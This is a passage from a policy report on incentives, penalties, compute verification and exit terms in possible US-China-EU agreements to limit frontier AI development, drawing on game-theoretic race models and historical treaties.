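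Offers that change the race itself are more difficult. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that a leading state may refuse even joint safety research if it would improve a rival's capabilities relative to its own. But they also describe how the United States, as the leader in the early 1960s, shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and shared protocols the best candidates for similar cooperation on AI.

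### A side payment in the base case

The following extension of the model of Roussel and colleagues is this report's own. It keeps the illustrative inputs of the base case, including the 15% risk of losing control. Suppose the frontrunner gives the laggard a benefit t for as long as both pause, with t in units of the value of winning safely. The frontrunner keeps to the pause when

PW − t ≥ Q[W − (1 − s)(1 + C)]

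Q, its chance of winning if it races alone, is 0.881. Solving for C shows that its cooperation threshold rises by t/(0.15 × 0.881). The laggard's chance of winning if it races alone is 0.731, so its threshold falls by t/(0.15 × 0.731).

| Payment t | Frontrunner's threshold | Laggard's threshold | Lowest C at which a joint pause can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 0.05 | 1.33 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
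| 0.076 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 0.10 | 1.71 | 1.31 | 1.71 |

Raising the payment to the laggard to about 0.076 makes a joint pause easier to sustain. Above that, the frontrunner becomes the obstacle, and each further increase makes the pause harder to sustain.

No payment works at C = 1.5, because the laggard would need at least 0.079 and the frontrunner would rather race than give more than 0.072. The two could still reach a deal if a concession gave the laggard about 10% more than the frontrunner lost by making it. Negotiators should therefore look first for things that the two sides value differently.

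The payment, t, also has to stop if the pause breaks down. If the laggard keeps t whether it pauses or races, t cancels out of its comparison of the two, so its threshold does not change.

This is why t should be something the frontrunner can give without losing its lead. Suppose it gives the laggard chips to keep, enough to cut the frontrunner's chance of winning under a joint pause from 62% to about 55%. During the pause, the chips are worth 0.076 to the laggard, as much as the best payment in the table. But they also raise the laggard's chance of winning if it cheats from 73% to 79%, so its threshold falls only to 1.83. A benefit of the same value that ends when the laggard cheats would lower the threshold to 1.53. If the agreement collapses, the frontrunner also enters the race with a smaller lead.

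Speed can be a suitable reward in other models. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) simulates development teams that give up some of their own speed to accelerate another team that has just behaved safely. In several scenarios this speeds up development and keeps it safe, while punishing unsafe teams can hold back innovation. However, the model rests on two assumptions that don't hold for two governments with secret laboratories: teams can see what the others did in the previous round, and a disaster harms only the team that took the risk.

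### Chip export controls as an offer

The United States has twice relaxed its chip controls in dealings with China, though not in return for any restraint on AI. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China after the United States tightened the controls in October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell it there, which stopped sales, but in July the administration promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, but by then Chinese regulators were questioning the company about security risks and discouraging purchases.

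The second offer was the H200, a much stronger chip about 18 months behind Nvidia's best, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*. Trump announced in December 2025 that he and Xi had agreed to allow exports, with 25% of the sales going to the US government. In January the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers. Nvidia had shown Alibaba and ByteDance the draft conditions and passed on their comments, according to testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026).

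Few of the chips reached their buyers. Each company had permission to buy up to 75,000 chips, but the companies pulled back in spring 2026 after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The Chinese government reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through American territory before delivery. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. James (2026) puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips and adds that most of these had to stay outside the mainland (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

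Figures published in November show that the United States had approved far more AI chips for China than had been delivered. American records for December 2025 to May 2026 list more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and its other licensed chips of the same generation to China, but did not explain why.

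The United States tightened its policy again on 16 November. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that the new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. China's foreign ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries. Four days later, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, Trump suggested that exporting advanced chips had been "destructive" because it let other countries catch up.

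Relaxing chip export controls benefits Chinese developers and Nvidia, and the US government takes a share of the revenue. In exchange, the United States gives up part of its lead over China, and many members of Congress from both parties object. Washington can stop future shipments but cannot recall chips already in Chinese data centres.

The H200 case also suggests that Beijing values these chips less than much of the American debate assumes. Chinese companies want foreign computing power, since they rent and smuggle it, but their government is willing to let them go without enough of it to build a domestic chip industry. An American negotiator who valued the H200 by its effect on the US lead would therefore give up more than Beijing believed it was receiving.

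A promise not to tighten controls further might be a better offer. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Washington would lose little of its existing lead by making such a promise, and could withdraw it the day China broke the agreement. But the president cannot promise on behalf of Congress. Several export control bills gained support in November, and legislators may attach some to the annual defence bill due in December, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The bills include the Chip Security Act, which would require technology that reveals a chip's location.

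Modest agreements may not need a concession on chips. AsiaOne reported that the spoken understanding on military AI that Bessent described to CNBC came out of a summit held three days after the new rule.

### Access to models and computing power

The most detailed comparison of ways to share AI's benefits is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They distinguish between sharing the resources needed to build AI, such as computing power and data, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the financial proceeds. They also discuss a leading state's possible motives for sharing, including supporting economic development in poorer countries, making those countries more technologically independent, and pursuing its own geopolitical aims, such as bringing other states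 into an agreement on AI.

Shared resources give recipients the most independence but can spread dangerous capabilities. Access to finished systems is quicker to arrange and easier to control, but leaves recipients dependent on the provider. Money is the most flexible incentive, but there may be little to share until AI earns very large profits.

A side payment works better if the recipient stays dependent on the provider. An American company that runs a model on its own servers can see what a customer is doing and cut off access within minutes, and it also earns fees. The main drawback is that customers might use the model's answers to train a rival model. Rented computing power is harder to supervise than a hosted model, but the owner can still switch it off, unlike a chip it has sold. In 2026, however, Washington licensed the sale of chips to China and then restricted rental.

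Access to models would probably attract the EU more than China. No European developer is at the frontier, and Europe's hospitals, manufacturers and regulators could benefit from earlier or cheaper access to the best systems. The Chinese government promotes its own companies' models and is unlikely to let public services depend on American servers, though it might value access for specific scientific uses such as drug discovery. Poorer countries would need more than access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that a lack of internet services, computing power or trained people also keeps them from benefiting.

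Using access to AI as a bargaining tool raises a moral objection. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, whether or not they helped to develop them. But access works as an incentive only if states that stay out of the agreement do not receive it. On this view, if essential medical care came to depend on AI, withholding it from people because their government refused to sign would be hard to defend. An agreement could avoid the worst of this conflict by making essential uses available to everyone and reserving commercial and scientific access for members.

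### Money and the ozone fund

An advantage of money is that the giver can pay in instalments and stop. It doesn't directly narrow the capability gap, although a recipient can spend it on data centres. The problem is the amount. If the United States valued a safe win at $10 trillion, a purely illustrative figure, a payment of 0.076 of that value would be $760 billion. Congress would have to approve the spending, and it is hard to imagine a senator voting to send China even a small part of that.

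A promise to share future gains requires no money now. Suppose the winner agrees to give the loser a share x of the prize, provided that both paused. Either state might end up paying, but the frontrunner is more likely to win, so it expects to pay x(2P − 1) more than it receives. In the base case that is 0.245x, so a promise to share 20% of the prize has almost the same effect on the thresholds as a payment of 0.05. The promise is hard to enforce, because if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, the loser has no means of collecting. The promise is easier to believe if the winner's advantage is small, but then the agreement needs smaller incentives.

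The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty that paid countries to comply. Developing countries that consumed little of these chemicals received ten extra years to meet the treaty's limits. In 1990 the parties also created a fund to cover the additional costs of compliance. The fund started with $160 million for three years, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The parties agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The treaty has 198 parties, and nearly all the chemicals it originally covered are out of use.

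The treaty also restricted trade with states that stayed outside it. Members stopped importing the controlled chemicals from them in 1990 and later stopped exporting to them, so refusing to join meant losing markets and supplies as well as the fund's money. The effects of the trade restrictions and the fund are hard to separate because both applied at the same time.

The fund is a limited comparison for AI because it paid to replace equipment in refrigerator and foam factories, and the new equipment gave no country a military advantage over another. A similar fund could pay for incident reporting offices, safety testing and secure data centres in dozens of countries. It could not compensate the United States or China for giving up a chance to win the AI race. If either government values winning in trillions of dollars, that loss would be many thousands of times larger than the fund's budget.

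### Trade concessions

Trade concessions barely affect the AI lead, and the United States and China already negotiate AI and trade together. Their joint Board of Trade first met on 13 November 2026 and planned a working group on agriculture. George Chen of The Asia Group told The Straits Times that a farm deal could help Trump politically after Republican losses in the midterms, particularly in agricultural states. Because those states also elect senators, Chinese soybean purchases could win Senate votes for a treaty that a larger concession to the American technology industry would not.

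China also has minerals to offer. NDTV reported that China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and other critical minerals to the United States, but that the suspension was due to expire in late November and China's Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures against the new chip rule. A guarantee of supply would be valuable to American manufacturers. It would be most useful in the kind of agreement Aarne and Petrie analyse, in which the laggard has to offer the likely winner something to persuade it to agree.

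Either side can withdraw a trade concession quickly, which makes it a good reward for continued restraint but also means that a quarrel about something else could end the agreement. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists an unfinished tariff deal and the new chip restrictions among the tests facing the relationship. The EU could also lose if China promises to buy more American food, because some of those purchases may replace European exports.

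### A share in decisions

Influence costs no money and is the offer most likely to attract states outside the race. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty-based international institution that would give these states a say in how AI develops and a share of its benefits. Many countries would join a moratorium on advanced AI development outside the institution, but only a few carefully screened researchers would work on the most advanced systems.

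Giving a joint laboratory the sole right to train models above a compute limit would hurt the companies that already lead. Among the plans Scholefield and colleagues review, one sets the limit at 10²³ operations and another at 10²⁴. Both are at least a hundred times below the frontier threshold of 10²⁶, so American companies would have to hand over all their frontier work, and Trump opposes any plan like this. China would also lose control of its leading laboratories, though it would gain access to research it currently lacks.

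Smaller forms of influence require the other parties to give up less. The EU could have a vote on test methods, or observers at joint evaluations, while the United States and China each kept a veto over decisions about their own developers. Voting rights are harder to withdraw than chips or money because they are normally part of the treaty. They are therefore reassuring to a party that expects others to break their promises, but a weak way of making that party comply.

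### Equal or proportional limits

How an agreement distributes its limits can itself be an incentive. Equal limits favour the laggard, which catches up while the frontrunner waits, whereas proportional limits preserve the frontrunner's lead.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set proportional limits on capital ships, allowing the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and accepted 60% after the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. This promise weakened their military position near Japan but made the smaller Japanese fleet safer at home. Many Japanese officers still resented the 60% ratio. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the limits ended in 1936. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies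 competed in building those.

A comparable ratio for computing power would be much less favourable to the United States than it sounds. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has five to seven times as much AI computing power as China, so a 5:3 ratio would let China's capacity triple or quadruple relative to America's. Preserving today's balance would require a ratio between 5:1 and 7:1, but Beijing already objects to measures that could stop it from catching up.

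In the base case, limits that made the two states equal would bring both cooperation thresholds to 1.59. But the frontrunner's chance of winning under a joint pause would fall from 62% to 50%, a loss of 0.12. A side payment of 0.076 that ends with the pause is smaller than that loss and lowers both thresholds slightly further, to 1.53. Equal limits are also hard to reverse, because a laggard that has caught up does not fall back when the agreement ends.

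Raising China's limit on a schedule could reduce the conflict. The limit might start near China's current capacity and rise each year in which inspectors found no violations, up to a level that the leader had already made safe. Japan's example suggests adding terms that make the smaller share less threatening to its holder, such as limits on the military use of the larger one. Like the naval treaty, a limit on chips alone would leave other ways to compete, above all better algorithms.

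### Which combinations leave nobody worse off

The table compares the agreement with and without each incentive. The marks are judgements based on the cases above, and a change of government could alter several of them.

| Incentive | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed chip controls | Cost: a smaller lead, only partly offset by sales | Gain: more computing power, though Beijing prefers domestic chips | Neutral: little direct effect on European developers |
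| A promise not to tighten chip controls | Cost: gives up a future means of pressure | Gain: its companies can plan | Neutral: data centres avoid new checks on customers |
| Hosted access to models | Neutral: fees offset some risk of copying | Gain: scientific uses, if it accepts dependence | Gain: it has no frontier developer |
| Money from the United States and the EU | Cost: taxpayers pay a rival | Gain: it can spend the money freely | Cost: it would have to contribute |
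| US-China tariff cuts | Gain: more exports, including farm goods | Gain: more exports | Cost: some exporters lose sales |
| Guaranteed supply of Chinese minerals | Gain: secure inputs for industry | Cost: gives up its strongest means of retaliation | Neutral: a gain if the guarantee includes the EU |
| A vote on common standards | Cost: outsiders influence its companies | Gain: influence over the leader | Gain: influence without a frontier laboratory |
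| Equal limits | Cost: it loses its lead | Gain: it catches up | Neutral: its developers are below the limits |
| Limits proportional to current capacity | Gain: it keeps its lead | Cost: it stays behind | Cost: its small share becomes permanent |
| Shared safety and verification methods | Gain: rivals' systems are safer | Gain: the same | Gain: better tools for its regulators |

The EU's mark for chip controls does not show the administrative burden. The November rule does not stop American chips from going to data centres in allied countries, but it requires checks on who uses them, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On 20 November, Trump raised the separate idea of banning American companies from building data centres abroad, though he said he had not yet discussed it with his advisers. Such a ban would hurt the EU much more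 than the November rule.

Only shared safety and verification methods benefit all three parties without an accompanying concession. Hosted access also leaves no party worse off if the provider can prevent copying. These two incentives are enough for an agreement on incident reports or safety information, because it requires little of any party.

An agreement on common standards needs a wider exchange of concessions. Tariff cuts would compensate the United States for giving others a vote on standards, and China would gain from both the cuts and the vote. The EU would lose some exports to China but would gain a vote and access to American models. Without those two benefits, the deal would help the United States and China at the EU's expense instead of helping all three.

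Verified limits on development are the hardest to balance. The most promising combination starts with proportional limits, lets China's share rise on a schedule, and adds an American promise not to tighten chip controls in return for guaranteed mineral supplies. The United States would keep most of its lead for some years, and China would have a way to catch up without relying on smuggling. The EU would need a minimum allowance so that the ratio did not fix its capacity at under 5%. Whether China would accept the starting ratio is very uncertain.

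Relaxed chip controls combined with money would fail because the United States would make both concessions and receive nothing in return. Equal limits combined with a vote for China on American standards would fail for the same reason.

A two-way exchange can also move the laggard's threshold further than the marks suggest. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the United States gives China something that costs 0.02 and is worth 0.05 to China, such as a promise on chip controls. China gives minerals that cost it 0.02 and are worth 0.04 to the United States. The United States gains a net 0.02 and China a net 0.03. The frontrunner's threshold falls to 0.80 and the laggard's to 1.95. If both states put C at 2, a joint pause that China would have broken can now hold. At C = 1.5 China would still break it, even though the exchange made both countries better off. Both results depend on the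 two benefits stopping as soon as one side races, and therefore on how quickly the other side would find out.

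## Setting inspection, penalties and exit so that states join and stay

An agreement needs penalties heavy enough that states expect to lose by cheating. But inspectors make mistakes, so an honest member risks being punished too, and heavier penalties make joining less attractive. Inspection also makes joining less attractive, because it reassures the other parties by exposing things that each would rather keep secret.

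### How large a penalty can be

A simple model posted online in August 2026 shows how these pressures limit the penalty. Its author says he has no formal training in game theory, but the algebra is correct. A developer can join and follow the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay out. Some symbols below differ from the original, so that C keeps its meaning as the cost of lost control:

- M is the value of membership.
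- K is the cost of following the rules.
- G is the extra gain from cheating, and H is the cost of hiding it.
- F is the penalty.
- a is the chance that a cheat is punished, and b is the chance that an honest member is punished by mistake.

| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Join and follow the rules | M − K − bF |
| Join and cheat | M + G − H − aF |
| Stay out | 0 |

Following the rules beats cheating when (a − b)F is greater than G + K − H. This gives the lowest penalty that works:

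F > (G + K − H) / (a − b)

Honest membership beats staying out when M − K − bF is greater than 0, which gives the highest:

F < (M − K) / b

The baseline inputs are illustrative. Membership is worth M = 0.80 if the agreement covers all frontier AI capacity, and proportionally less if it covers only part, so M is 0.48 at 60% coverage. With K = 0.20, G = 0.35, H = 0.10, a = 50% and b = 6%, the penalty has to be between 1.02 and 4.67. A penalty of 1.46 leaves equal margins of 0.19 against cheating and against staying out. At that penalty, states participate honestly only if the agreement covers more than 36% of frontier capacity, counting only capacity that inspectors can credibly check.

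| Change to the baseline | Lowest penalty that deters cheating | Highest penalty that honest members accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| Chance of punishing a cheat falls to 25% | 2.37 | 4.67 |
| Chance of punishing an honest member rises to 12% | 1.18 | 2.33 |
| Coverage falls to 30% | 1.02 | 0.67 |

In the last row no penalty works, because any penalty large enough to deter cheating also keeps honest developers out. Better detection lowers the smallest penalty that deters cheating without changing the largest one that honest developers will accept, so it is usually safer than a larger fine. However, inspectors who catch more cheats by acting on weaker evidence will also punish more honest members.

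### When the party is a state

No court can fine the United States or China, so the penalty has to be something the other members can do themselves, such as stopping side payments, cutting off chip supplies, imposing sanctions or resuming the AI race. Most of these penalties also hurt the state that imposes them, so a government thinking of cheating may doubt that the others would use them.

Staying outside the agreement is also rarely worth zero to a state. If it is worth O, the highest penalty the state would accept becomes (M − K − O)/b. If refusing to join means a race worth −0.20 to the state, it would accept a penalty of up to 8.0, with the other baseline inputs unchanged. If the other states would restrain themselves anyway, making it worth 0.10 to stay outside, the maximum would fall to 3.0.

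Mistaken accusations are harder to correct between states. A company can appeal against a fine, but a wrongly accused government may suspect that its rival invented the evidence. It may then leave the agreement, even if the penalty was small.

### What inspection exposes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft agreement of November 2025, describes a demanding inspection regime in detail. Each government would declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The declaration would list the location, number and serial numbers of the chips, and the government would update it at least every 90 days.

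The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data and, on request, provide saved copies of the model. Each run would also need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site before it started. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away, and sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Even so, the draft lists leaks of sensitive information among its risks.

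The United States would lose most from leaked weights or training methods, because its laboratories are ahead. A full declaration would reveal how many smuggled and domestic chips China has. Both countries would also give a rival a list of targets. The draft presents concentrated clusters as an advantage partly because other states could disable them if their owner broke the agreement. The EU has fewer frontier secrets to protect, but the threshold is low enough to cover clusters at many universities and ordinary companies.

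Analysts expect both the United States and China to resist such inspections. Chatham House expects China to object because model weights are confidential, and Lee and Hedlin think both countries will take a long time to reach binding, verifiable agreements. These are predictions, since no government has formally proposed such inspections.

In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. But neither Chinese nor American law requires a laboratory to give independent evaluators continuing access while it develops a model. A treaty with intrusive inspection would therefore give foreigners more access than either country's law guarantees to its own independent experts.

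The United States would also need more inspectors. According to Lee and Hedlin, the main federal body for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

### Methods that reveal less

Several proposals would let a country prove facts about its chips without opening its laboratories. One is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as non-invasive. The method shows where a chip is but not what it is doing. The paper suggests using export controls to test methods that a later international agreement could adopt.

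*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking what chips are doing by monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world. A fingerprint is a short code, computed from data, that inspectors can later use to check that a declared record is genuine. Inspectors would not need to examine each chip, because the method works on a whole cluster.

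Inspectors could also limit how fast chips communicate. With current methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. Slow cables would therefore let a data centre run existing models while making it hard to train new ones.

| Method | Intrusiveness | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Usable now, but takes many staff and cannot be continuous |
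| Remote video inspection | Fairly high, but only during set-up | Relatively established |
| Location checks by signal delay | Low | New to export enforcement, but possible with existing technology |
| Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic | Lower than checking each chip | Research proposal |
| Secure processors on chips | Low once installed | Years away for versions that resist a capable state |

The rating of on-site inspection comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which also cites a framework for AI audits. The framework's highest level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. Its developers do not yet consider this level feasible. According to the draft agreement, secure on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready within months.

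The two sides would also have to trust the processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the protective casing for the other's chips, since each would want a casing its rival could not open. They also suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

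None of these methods helps with a data centre that inspectors do not know about. According to the draft agreement, intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, but it is uncertain whether they could find sites with 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that its own figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but does not establish the smallest detectable size.

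Hidden sites of this size could break the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations before inspectors found them. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit. At the same efficiency, 1,000 would need about 12 days and 10,000 little more than a day. Reaching the frontier threshold of 10²⁶ would take 10,000 chips about four months. Inspectors would therefore have a reasonable chance of stopping a secret frontier project but could easily miss a smaller violation. Detecting smaller violations would depend largely on records of chip sales and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

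*How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before technical limits do. It also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and what should happen after someone finds a violation.

### Fast detection and fast retaliation

Aarne and Petrie apply their condition for joining, U × (1 − D) × w < 1, to members tempted to cheat. U is still the value of winning and D the risk of catastrophe, but w is now a member's chance of winning after being the first to cheat. This chance depends mainly on how soon the other side notices and responds.

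With U at 1.5 and D at 10%, quick detection keeps w near 50%, so cheating is worth about 0.7 and keeping the agreement is worth 1. If the cheating state can build a long lead in secret and w rises to 90%, cheating is worth about 1.2 and the agreement fails.

Adding detection to the base case of the race model gives a similar result. The inputs are illustrative, and the extension is not part of the paper by Roussel and colleagues. Let d be the chance that a rival notices cheating early enough to race on equal terms. A state keeps to the pause if

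payoff from joint pause ≥ (1 − d) × payoff from racing alone + d × payoff from joint race

At C = 1.5, the laggard gets 0.38 from a joint pause, 0.46 from racing alone and 0.10 from a joint race. It keeps to the pause if d is at least 22%.

| Cost of lost control (C) | Detection the frontrunner needs to face | Detection the laggard needs to face |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1.5 | None | 22% |
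| 3 | None | None |

No side payment could sustain the pause at C = 1.5, but a fairly modest chance of early detection can. Detection can even sustain a pause at C = 0.5, where the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspection therefore partly compensates for governments' lack of fear. But if a false alarm restarts the race at C = 1.5, the frontrunner loses 0.32 and the laggard loses 0.28, so both have good reason to check the evidence before reacting.

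Retaliation fails when the threat to race is not believable, as in the Subversion case, where the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does. With a gap of 0.2 and C = 2, the laggard can raise its payoff from 0.12 to 0.21 by cheating openly. The frontrunner would need a different penalty, such as cutting off chips or trade, that lowers the laggard's payoff by at least 0.09. If it had only a 50% chance of catching the laggard, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

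The design of the chips also affects stability. Aarne and Petrie compare agreements that only verify what chips do with agreements under which the chips block forbidden work. Under the second kind, a government cannot simply order its data centres to break the rules. But if one side secretly finds a way to unlock its chips, its rival's chips remain locked and the cheating side can build a large lead. With verification alone, both sides can respond at once. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification is probably more stable, unless a few hours of cheating could bring decisive power, which they do not find plausible at present.

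A different weakness of verification alone is that both sides keep many unrestricted chips, so a collapse of the agreement could lead to a very fast race. Trust would also be hard to rebuild after a violation, because finding one secret data centre would make the other side wonder how many others exist. The state that cheated could offer more intrusive inspections for a time, but only if both governments still wanted the agreement.

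### Ending or relaxing the limits

A government will be wary of limits that might never end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines what could trigger a higher limit on training compute or end the agreement. None of the arms control and environmental treaties it surveys has a provision to end once it achieves a particular goal. They mainly cover what happens when a member wants to leave.

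Finke grades seven options on four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition shows that the danger has fallen, and verifiability is how easily everyone can tell that the condition has been met. The other two are how much freedom a state keeps and whether earlier treaties provide a good precedent.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limits | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
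| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be agreed later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed date for ending the limits is easy to check, but developers can prepare to race as soon as it arrives. Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for ending them because it concerns the danger itself. It could mean, for example, that paid testers fail to make a powerful model produce harmful output, or that a council of experts gives its approval. But experts may weigh unemployment and extinction differently from the governments they advise. If the condition is a record without incidents, someone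 who wants the limits to stay could deliberately cause one.

Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. This plan lets states sign before they settle the hardest question, which is when to relax the limits. But a state eager to race could reject every proposal and wait for the five years to run out.

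The capability gap affects which conditions the parties want. Finke argues that a larger gap allows more weight on accuracy and less on verifiability and precedent, assuming the leader cares most about reducing risk. The laggard has reason to prefer a condition it can check for itself, such as a date. American laboratories would probably play a large part in deciding whether AI had become safe, and Beijing might suspect them of timing that decision to suit themselves.

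Aarne and Petrie describe a related disagreement about guarantees. A leading state would rather keep advancing its AI while promising not to use it to threaten others' survival, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A lagging state would rather have a guarantee that preserves the balance of power, because it would be too weak to bargain by the time unforeseen weapons appeared. Applied to exit, this disagreement suggests that the leading state would want the limits to end when development is safe, while the lagging state would want them to last until it has caught up.

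A short notice period for withdrawal also favours the United States, which has several times as much computing power as China and could restart large training runs sooner. Finke bases his four-month period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. China would benefit from longer notice, such as the two years required by the Washington Naval Treaty.

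### The draft agreement of November 2025

The draft agreement is much harder to leave. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on the dangers of superintelligence, wrote it to last indefinitely. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events, with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

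| Term | Finke's recommendation | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited |
| Notice of withdrawal | Four months | 12 months |
| Chips of a state that leaves | No surrender in the recommendation | Handed over or disabled |
| Who agrees to relax the limits | The parties, or a chosen group of them | The Executive Council |

Strict exit terms deter joining in the same way as heavy penalties. In the illustrative penalty model, an honest member gains 0.19 from joining at the balanced penalty. If a state saw a 20% chance that it would later want to leave, and would lose 1 by leaving, the expected loss of 0.20 would outweigh that gain. The United States has the most chips to surrender, so it would be the hardest state to persuade to accept such terms.

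The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. The council could add other states later, but until then the EU would have no vote. Both governments would have to agree to new decisions, and each could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Together they could also amend the agreement for all members. The United States and China would also have to jointly approve sales of chipmaking equipment between members, including exports by the Dutch company ASML.

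This arrangement reflects where frontier development takes place and protects both powers from being outvoted. But it also weakens enforcement against them, because inspecting a suspected secret site requires the council's consensus, so either government could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by giving both governments all of the technical body's information and letting each gather its own intelligence.

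As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb another state's AI facilities if it had credible evidence of a serious violation. This threat might deter a small country. An attack by the United States or China on the other could lead to nuclear war, so each would probably rely on sanctions or on resuming the AI race instead.

In an online discussion of the draft, a reader objected that it does not explain why either power would join. The reader argued that if China proposed the agreement, Americans could say it was trying to slow them down, and that even a worried president would have to persuade politicians and business leaders to give up power permanently. The reader also recalled that after the Second World War, the Soviet Union rejected an American offer to put nuclear weapons under international control.

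A defender of the draft replied that it assumes at least some world leaders are already very worried about superintelligence. In that case, a country could join and keep using AI chips, or stay out and risk losing them or having its projects disrupted. The defender said this incentive comes mainly from the leaders' concern, not from the agreement's wording, and had little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms.

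This is a good answer for countries that would join later, because an existing coalition could deny them chips, but it does not work for the first two members. Until both have joined, no coalition can threaten either of them, and each has its own chip designers. The draft acknowledges that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to stop AI development.

Scher and colleagues' other answer is to begin with smaller steps. In their staged version, secure communication channels and annual confidential reports on high-risk systems come well before any ban. The US-China incident channel resembles the proposed communication channels. The annual reports would be a harder test of willingness, because each government would have to tell its rival where its data centres are and how much capacity they have.

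## Judging what the European Union can contribute without leading AI laboratories

Under the draft agreement of November 2025, the EU would start without a vote. To get better terms, or to make a deal between the United States and China more likely, the EU has to offer them something they want or threaten to withhold something they would miss. Its possible means of influence differ in what the EU controls, whom they affect, what Europe gives up by using them and how well they have worked.

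| Means | What the EU controls | Whom it affects | Cost to the EU | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
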